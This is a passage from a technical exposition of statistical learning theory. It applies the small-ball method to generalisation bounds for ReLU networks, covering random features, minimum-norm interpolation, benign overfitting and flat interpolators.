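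Their assumptions exclude extreme cases of both kinds described above. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the weight vectors have length at most $c_w$, and each unit's activation boundary lies within distance 3 of the origin, so every unit is active on at least 0.13% of inputs. Every network must also have norm at least 1. Because the weights are bounded, nearly cancelling units such as those in $h$ can produce only a small function, which the lower limit on the norm excludes.

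For $m$ units and high precision, the required sample size is of order $m^5c_w^4d\,(u/s)^2$, with a failure probability of at most $17e^{-u/4}$. Learning requires the small-ball condition for differences of networks, which can have any norm. Goeßmann and Kutyniok therefore consider only differences with norm above some $t$ and divide them by their norm. The division can increase the weights by a factor of up to $1/t$, and the sample size scales with $c_w^4$, so it grows like $t^{-4}$. Even without noise, the squared error therefore falls only like $1/\sqrt N$, the same order as in the table for $\theta$ proportional to $r^2$.

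Non-convexity weakens their result for general targets. If the best network has root-mean-square error $\|\xi\|$, their bound on the error of a network that minimises the training loss tends to $3\|\xi\|$ as the sample grows, rather than to $\|\xi\|$. The mean of the noise term can be as low as $-2\|\xi\|\|h\|$, so the quadratic term is certain to outweigh it only for networks further than $2\|\xi\|$ from the best one. Adding the best network's own error, $\|\xi\|$, gives $3\|\xi\|$. The bound is useful when the best network nearly fits the target, but not for noisy data.

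### Distinct units

The proof of the error bound needs the small-ball condition only for differences from $f^*$, and in the two-unit example one of the networks has two identical units. Suppose instead that

$$f^*(x)=\max(\langle a,x\rangle,0)+\max(\langle b,x\rangle,0),$$

where the angle $\alpha$ between $a$ and $b$ is strictly between 0 and $\pi$. Changing the weights slightly, to $a+a'$ and $b+b'$, changes the function by approximately

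$$h(x)\approx\langle a',x\rangle\,\mathbf 1\{\langle a,x\rangle>0\}+\langle b',x\rangle\,\mathbf 1\{\langle b,x\rangle>0\}.$$

Some inputs activate only the first unit and others only the second, so $h$ cannot vanish unless $a'$ and $b'$ are both zero. For fixed $a$ and $b$, all such small changes therefore satisfy the condition with the same two positive constants. These constants do not depend on $d$, because $h$ depends on $x$ only through its products with four vectors.

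The constants do depend on the angle $\alpha$. If $b'=-a'$, the two terms cancel wherever both units are active, so their sum is non-zero only where exactly one unit is active. For Gaussian inputs this has probability $\alpha/\pi$, so $\theta$ is at most 0.056 for an angle of 10 degrees and 0.0056 for 1 degree. Marcondes remarks that proving the condition for a fixed $f^*$ is usually no easier than proving it for every pair of functions. Fixing $f^*$ does help here, since the condition fails for the class as a whole, but the learner does not know $f^*$ and so cannot check the angle.

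One could instead restrict the class to networks whose units are all distinct. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists two assumptions behind earlier efficient algorithms for Gaussian inputs: positive output weights and a well-conditioned matrix of hidden weights. Positive output weights prevent the units within one network from cancelling, as Chen, Klivans and Meka point out, but they don't help with the small-ball condition because the difference of two such networks has output weights of both signs.

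Requiring a well-conditioned weight matrix excludes the two-unit example. The matrix with rows $(1,\varepsilon)$ and $(1,-\varepsilon)$ has singular values $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so a lower bound on the smallest singular value keeps $\varepsilon$ away from 0. But the rows can be linearly independent only if there are no more units than input dimensions, which excludes most wide networks. Ordinary training also does not enforce the bound.

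### Limited accuracy

For ReLU networks of any depth without biases, Chen, Klivans and Meka prove a bound that allows $\theta$ to depend on the distance. Let $h$ have slope at most $\Lambda$ and norm at least $r$, and suppose that it depends on a Gaussian input only through $k$ directions. Without biases, doubling the input doubles $h$, so one can treat the length of the input separately from its direction. On each region where $h$ is linear, the bound on the slope limits how much of the norm can come from a few directions, and the random length then carries $h$ above the required level often enough. Their proof gives

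$$\theta\ \ge\ \Pr\big(|g|\ge\kappa\sqrt{2k}\big)\,\frac{r^2}{2k\Lambda^2},$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable. For fixed $\kappa$ the first factor falls exponentially with $k$. Choosing $\kappa=1/\sqrt{2k}$ avoids this and leaves $\theta\ge0.16\,r^2/(k\Lambda^2)$.

This bound applies to differences of deep networks without any condition on their individual weights, but its dependence on $r^2$ puts it in the last row of the table. It is also far from tight for the two-unit example: at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\kappa=1/2$ it gives about $3\times10^{-8}$, while the two networks differ with probability 0.0064.

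Chen, Klivans and Meka use the bound to find the directions on which an unknown network depends. They keep only the examples with large outputs, whose inputs tend to have an unusually large component in at least one relevant direction. The bound ensures that there are enough such examples. After finding one direction, they subtract an estimate of what the network does along it and repeat the search. The number of samples needed grows only linearly with $d$, but exponentially with the size of the network and the required accuracy.

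Learning does not require the units to be distinct either. Chen, Dou and colleagues avoid that assumption by merging units that are close enough together. In the two-unit example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, replacing the two units with one of twice the size changes the function by a mean square of only $4\times10^{-7}$. Even so, merging causes an error that can hide the units still to be found, so the difficulty is deciding which units are close enough to merge. They compare the units at several scales and first learn those with a clear gap around them. For a fixed number of units, the number of samples and the running time are polynomial in $d$ and the inverse of the error. For networks with positive output weights, *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) shows that polynomially many samples are enough, again without assuming that the units are separated.

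## Where has the argument worked for network models?

The small-ball argument gives a complete generalisation bound for networks whose hidden layers stay fixed during training, because the output is then linear in the last layer's weights. For networks that train their hidden layers or have more weights than examples, it has mostly been one step in proofs that also need other tools. The calculations below without a named source are short derivations from Mendelson's theorem.

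### Frozen hidden layers

The random-feature method draws the hidden weights at random, keeps them fixed and fits only the output weights. If the last hidden layer computes the features $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_m$, the class consists of the functions $\sum_j t_j\varphi_j(x)$, a linear space of dimension at most $m$. We can replace the features by combinations that have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated, in the sense that the product of any two has mean zero. The calculation for linear regression then applies without change. If the mean of $\xi^2$ given $X$ never exceeds $\sigma^2$ and $N\ge(32/\kappa\theta)^2m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta-2e^{-\theta^2N/2}$

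$$\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\ \le\ \Big(\frac{32}{\kappa^2\theta}\Big)^2\frac{\sigma^2m}{\delta N}.$$

Marcondes's own bound for linear classes, in *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, has the same condition on $N$ but a constant 200 times larger. Adding features usually reduces $\sigma^2$, because $\xi$ includes whatever the frozen features cannot express, but it also increases $m/N$.

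The constants $\kappa$ and $\theta$ depend on the moments of all combinations of the features, so the moments of the separate features can be misleading. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the features are ReLUs $\max(\langle w_j,x\rangle,0)$ with unit weight vectors. The mean fourth power of each feature is 6 times the square of its mean square, however the $w_j$ are arranged. If the weight vectors are mutually perpendicular, which requires $m\le d$, the features are independent. The mean fourth power of any combination is then at most 6.8 times the square of its mean square, so the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives $\theta\ge0.08$ at $\kappa=1/2$ for every such $m$. Random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular when $m$ is far below $d$.

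Now let the inputs be two-dimensional and space the weight vectors evenly around the circle. If $u_-$, $u$ and $u_+$ are three neighbours, the combination

$$\max(\langle u_-,x\rangle,0)+\max(\langle u_+,x\rangle,0)-2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi}m\big)\max(\langle u,x\rangle,0)$$

is zero wherever all three units are active and wherever none is. It differs from zero on only $4/m$ of the inputs, so $\theta\le4/m$. With $m=1{,}000$ and $\kappa=1/2$, the theorem requires at least 256 billion examples in the plane, against 640 million for perpendicular weights. As with histograms, the extra factor comes from the counting argument and says little about how many examples least squares needs.

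Marcondes holds the number of features fixed, so the dependence of $\kappa$ and $\theta$ on $m$ does not affect his comparisons. Choosing among several sets of features again loosens the bound, because the argument has to pass to the convex hull, as with sparse linear functions. Suppose someone draws ten sets of 100 random features and keeps the set that fits best. If one of the sets can express the true regression function and the noise is independent, the bound holds with 100 replaced by the dimension of the hull, which can be 1,000.

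### More features than examples

When a network has more weights than examples, as modern networks often do, no bound of this kind can hold for the whole class. If $m>N$, the $N$ equations $\sum_jt_j\varphi_j(X_i)=0$ have a non-zero solution $t$. If the features are linearly independent as functions, then $h=\sum_jt_j\varphi_j$ has positive norm, and scaling $t$ makes that norm as large as we like. But $f^*+h$ still agrees with $f^*$ at every sample point. Better values of $\kappa$ and $\theta$ cannot help, because the sample average of $h^2$ is zero even when $\kappa=\theta=1$.

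The same is true of a network with trained hidden layers if its last hidden layer has more than $N$ units that compute linearly independent functions, because we can keep the hidden weights of $f^*$ and change only the output weights. The lower bound based on the version space implies that no other procedure can reliably do better over such a class. A useful theorem must therefore either restrict the class or analyse the particular solution that training finds.

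### Limiting the size of the coefficients

A natural restriction is to bound the length of the coefficient vector by $R$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the vector of features and let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^{\mathsf T}]$. The function with coefficients $t$ in the eigenvector basis has squared $L_2$ norm $\sum_j\lambda_jt_j^2$. When $\lambda_j$ is small, even a large $t_j$ barely changes the function.

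The differences from $f^*$ have coefficient vectors of length at most $2R$, and at distance $r$ they also satisfy $\sum_j\lambda_jt_j^2\le r^2$. Combining the two limits with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the localised Rademacher average by

$$\sqrt{\frac2N\sum_j\min\{4R^2\lambda_j,\ r^2\}} .$$

This uses only second moments, so heavy tails do no harm. The small-ball theorem requires the average to be at most $\kappa\theta r/32$, and that holds if

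$$\sum_j\min\Big\{\frac{4R^2\lambda_j}{r^2},\,1\Big\}\ \le\ \frac{(\kappa\theta)^2N}{2{,}048}.$$

The left side is roughly the number of directions in which the class can still vary noticeably at distance $r$. It replaces the number of features, which may now be infinite.

Suppose $\lambda_j=1/j^2$. The terms up to $j=2R/r$ each equal 1, and the rest add up to about $2R/r$, so the sum is about $4R/r$. So $r_Q$ is at most of order $R/N$, and without noise the squared error is of order $R^2/N^2$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the same calculation for the noise radius gives a squared error of order $(\sigma^2R/N)^{2/3}$. For $R=\sigma=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, this is about 0.002, ignoring constants.

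Equal eigenvalues are much less favourable. If $m$ of them equal $\lambda$ and the rest are zero, two functions in the class are at most $2R\sqrt\lambda$ apart. At every distance up to that limit, the sum equals $m$, which is too large when $m$ exceeds $N$. The difficulty is inherent in the problem, because if $f^*=0$ and $m>N$, the class contains functions of norm $R\sqrt\lambda$, the largest possible, that vanish on the whole sample. With a million independent Gaussian features and 1,000 examples, the sample reveals only about 0.1% of the squared length of the target's coefficient vector.

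The class must also satisfy the small-ball condition, which the eigenvalues do not determine. Restricting the length of $t$ does not help, because rescaling a function does not change $\kappa$ or $\theta$. Independent Gaussian features with variances $1/j^2$ have $\theta=0.617$ at $\kappa=1/2$. The features $\sqrt2\cos(\pi jx)/j$, with $x$ uniform on $[0,1]$, have the same eigenvalues, but no positive $\theta$ works for them. They generate the functions of mean zero whose slopes have root mean square at most $\pi R$. These include functions that are zero except for an arbitrarily narrow upward tent next to a downward one. Marcondes makes the same objection to Sobolev balls, classes defined by limits on the mean squares of derivatives.

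Even so, the estimate $R/N$ is nearly correct for the cosines. If two functions in the class agree at every sample point and the largest gap between neighbouring points is $w$, the functions are at most $4Rw$ apart, because the slope of their difference is too small for it to grow much within a gap. The largest gap is typically about $(\log N)/N$. Using the small-ball condition only at distances above $r$ gives $\theta$ of order $r/R$ and a much worse bound on the squared error, of order $R^2N^{-2/3}$.

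### Networks near their initialisation

The ball of coefficients also describes the linearised networks near Cao and Gu's initial weights, with the entries of the gradient as features. The earlier estimate of order $R^2/N$ for the squared radius of their version space used only the sum of the eigenvalues, so it would improve if the eigenvalues decayed fast.

For one hidden layer and inputs on a circle, we can find the decay directly. Two inputs at angle $\alpha$ both activate a random ReLU unit with probability $(\pi-\alpha)/(2\pi)$. In the limit of infinite width, the product of their gradient vectors, divided by the width, is therefore

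$$\frac{(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha}{2\pi}.$$

This function has a corner at $\alpha=0$, so its Fourier coefficients, which give the eigenvalues, fall like $1/j^2$. Without noise, the eigenvalue calculation suggests a squared error of order $R^2/N^2$.

The small-ball condition fails in this limit, however. As noted earlier, two units at angle $\alpha$ allow a change in the weights that affects the output on only a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of inputs. In a fixed dimension, the smallest angle between weight vectors tends to zero as the width grows, and so does $\theta$. On the circle, 1,000 evenly spaced units give $\theta\le0.002$. In high dimensions, the smallest angle stays large until the network is much wider. Among a million random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, it is typically about 77 degrees. Pairs of units then don't force $\theta$ to be small, but combinations of many units still might.

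### Interpolation with the smallest norm

One can also study the solution that training selects, rather than restrict the class. When gradient descent starts from zero and fits the output weights by least squares, each step adds a linear combination of the sample's feature vectors. With more features than examples, it therefore converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. This vector also fits the noise, but its predictions can still be accurate, which is called benign overfitting.

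A model with two groups of uncorrelated features of mean zero shows how this can happen. Let $k$ strong features have variance 1 and $m$ weak features have variance $\lambda$, with $m$ far above $N$. The target is a linear function of the strong features, with coefficient vector $t^*$, plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $B$ be the $N\times m$ matrix of the weak features on the sample. If these features are well behaved, $BB^{\mathsf T}$ is close to $\lambda m$ times the identity matrix. Fitting a residual vector $v$ exactly with the weak features then takes coefficients of squared length about $|v|^2/(\lambda m)$. The shortest interpolating vector therefore treats the strong features almost as if it minimised the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda m$ times the squared length of their coefficients. Its squared prediction error is about

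$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac kN+\frac Nm\Big)+\Big(\frac{\lambda m}{N}\Big)^2|t^*|^2 .$$

The term $N/m$ accounts for the error from fitting the noise. It is small because the noise is spread over many weak features, each of which barely affects predictions on new inputs. With $k=10$, $N=1{,}000$, $m=100{,}000$, $\lambda=0.0001$ and $\sigma=|t^*|=1$, the total is about 0.02, even though the fitted function passes through every noisy observation.

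Small-ball arguments can supply two of the lower bounds that such a proof needs. For the strong features, the usual lower isometry holds once $N$ is a large enough multiple of $k$. For the weak features, no lower bound can hold over all $m$ coefficients, because $B$ sends some non-zero vectors to zero. The proof needs a lower bound on $|B^{\mathsf T}v|$ over vectors $v$ with only $N$ entries. If the weak features are independent with the same distribution, the columns of $B$ are $m$ independent random vectors in $\mathbb{R}^N$, so $m$ now plays the part of the sample size and $N$ that of the dimension. If linear functions of these columns satisfy the small-ball condition and $m\ge(32/\kappa\theta)^2N$, then with high probability

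$$|B^{\mathsf T}v|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa^2\theta}{16}\,\lambda m\,|v|^2\qquad\text{for all }v .$$

The weak features can therefore absorb the noise even if their fourth moments are infinite. To estimate the strong coefficients, the proof must also bound the largest eigenvalue of $BB^{\mathsf T}$ or allow for the unequal weight that heavy-tailed features give to different examples. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm interpolant estimator in linear regression* (Shang, Adamczak and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of split into a method called feature space decomposition and applies it to solutions that minimise an $\ell_q$ norm, the $q$-th root of the sum of $|t_j|^q$.

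A similar argument works for networks whose hidden units have random weights, even though the units are not independent as functions of the input. Given the inputs $X_1,\dots,X_N$, the units are independent draws, so we can apply the small-ball condition to the functions $\sum_iv_i\max(\langle w,X_i\rangle,0)$ of the random weight vector $w$. Weights and inputs have exchanged roles, so the earlier examples still apply. For perpendicular inputs of equal length and Gaussian weights, $\theta\ge0.08$ at $\kappa=1/2$, and the theorem requires 640,000 units per training example. If three inputs lie close together on a line, $\theta$ is close to zero.

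*On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* contains a full theorem of this type. It concerns kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs with independent coordinates, in a dimension that grows with the sample. The small-ball property of polynomials, mentioned earlier, supplies the lower isometry for those of low degree. If $N$ lies between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$ and the target is regular enough, the squared error of the minimum-norm interpolant is at most of order

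$$\frac{d^k}{N}+\frac{N}{d^{k+1}} .$$

The roughly $d^k$ polynomials of degree up to $k$ act as the strong features, and those of degree $k+1$ absorb the noise. Ignoring constants, the bound for $d=100$ is about 0.2 at $N=1{,}000$, rises to about 1 at $N=10{,}000$ and falls back to 0.2 at $N=100{,}000$. The theorem also covers some very wide networks, because gradient descent with very small steps from a suitable initialisation converges to such an interpolant. Training barely changes the hidden weights of these networks, so the result does not extend to networks that learn new features.

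### Trained hidden weights and nonnegative output weights

*Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2021) uses a closely related step for networks with a trained hidden layer. It shows that if a network of any width has nonnegative output weights $a_j$ and a small training error, the sum of these weights must be small.

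The argument is simplest for step units, which output 1 when $\langle w_j,x\rangle\ge0$ and 0 otherwise. Assume that for some $\eta>0$ every unit vector $w$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\langle w,X\rangle\ge\eta)\ \ge\ \eta .$$

This resembles the small-ball condition for linear functions, with a fixed level and without the absolute value. Counting, followed by a net argument, shows that with high probability every possible unit is active on at least $\eta N/2$ of the sample points. The average output of the network on the sample is therefore at least $\frac\eta2\sum_ja_j$. Let $M$ be the mean of $|Y|$. If the training error is at most $\delta^2$, the average output is also at most $\delta+2M$ with high probability, and so

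$$\sum_ja_j\ \le\ \frac{2(\delta+2M)}{\eta}.$$

For standard Gaussian inputs one can take $\eta=0.3$. With $M=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the sum is then at most 14, regardless of the number of units. The result fails without the restriction on signs, because adding two identical units with opposite output weights can make the sum of the absolute output weights arbitrarily large without changing the function. The net argument also requires the inputs to have length of order $\sqrt d$ with very high probability, which Mendelson's proof does not require.

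After limiting the output weights, Gamarnik and colleagues derive their generalisation bound from the fat-shattering dimension, not from the small-ball condition itself. The fat-shattering dimension measures how many points a class of functions can fit in every up-and-down pattern by a given margin. This part of the argument needs bounded labels, and its constants are large. To keep the test error of a step network within 0.1 of the training error, with the sum of output weights at most 14, it requires more than $3\times10^{17}d$ examples, times an unspecified constant.

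Their step combines with Mendelson's theorem to give a bound that does rest on a form of the condition. Consider ReLU networks of any width whose hidden weight vectors have length 1 and whose nonnegative output weights sum to at most $A$. These networks form a convex set, because the weighted average of two of them is another, wider one. For Gaussian inputs, the mean fourth power of any difference is at most $24A^4$, which gives $\theta\ge0.023\,(r/A)^4$ at distance $r$ or more, with $\kappa=1/2$. The Rademacher average is at most $4A\sqrt{d/N}$, whatever the width. If the target belongs to the class and there is no noise, the squared error of ERM is therefore at most of order

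$$A^2\Big(\frac dN\Big)^{1/5}.$$

The learner does not have to impose the limit $A$ in the ReLU version of Gamarnik and colleagues' theorem. If $N$ is a large enough multiple of $d\log d$, then with high probability any such network that fits the sample exactly has output weights that sum to at most about $20M$.

The bound is very weak, because it is smaller than the largest possible squared distance in the class only when $N$ exceeds about 120 million times $d$. Truncating the squares improves the rate to $(d/N)^{1/3}$ under the same bound on the fourth moment.

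### Flat interpolators

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the training loss without changing the network's output. Flatness, measured here by the sum of the curvatures in all weight directions, therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network predicts. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) instead studies the flattest interpolators, those whose total curvature is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

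One result applies to two-layer ReLU networks without biases, with standard Gaussian inputs, as many examples as input dimensions, and targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. Interpolators whose hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to those directions are sharper than the minimum by a factor of at least order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithms, even after the best possible rescaling. So although rescaling can make a good network look sharp, it cannot make every bad network look flat.

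Their positive result requires at least $2N$ hidden units and a target that is almost exactly a sum of such units. It covers interpolators whose output weights are all at most a specified constant times $1/m$ once the hidden weights are scaled to length 1. The excess risk then falls as a power of $1/N$, at best as $1/\sqrt N$. For $N=10{,}000$ and $m=20{,}000$, the best rate requires noise with a standard deviation below about $7\times10^{-7}$, ignoring constants. Vardhan and colleagues identify these interpolators with the flattest ones. The match is not exact for ReLU units, because the flatness measure depends only on the sum of the absolute output weights, and a single unit can account for the whole sum.

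The theorem's proof relies mainly on convex duality and concentration, and does not assume the small-ball condition. The experiments used 500 examples in 100 dimensions and a network of 5,000 hidden units with fixed hidden weights. The output weights were the flattest that fit the data. Flatter solutions had lower test error when the targets were sums of five units, but flatness had no clear link to test error when the target was a single ReLU unit.

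As they acknowledge, the theorems hold with high probability for a single network, not for all the flattest interpolators at once. This matters because training chooses the hidden weights after seeing the sample. Suppose the target is one ReLU unit with a weight vector $w^*$ of length 1, there is no noise, and $N=d/2$. Let $w$ be the projection of $w^*$ onto the span of the sample inputs. The unit with weight vector $w$ fits every example and, after rescaling, is flatter than the true unit because $w$ has length about 0.71. Splitting it into $m$ identical units with equal output weights gives a network of the kind the theorem describes, but the squared error of this network is at least about $1/8$, a quarter of the mean square of the target. A lower isometry over all units would exclude this network, and Xia and Zhou's theorem provides one for single units once $N$ is a large enough multiple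 of $d$.
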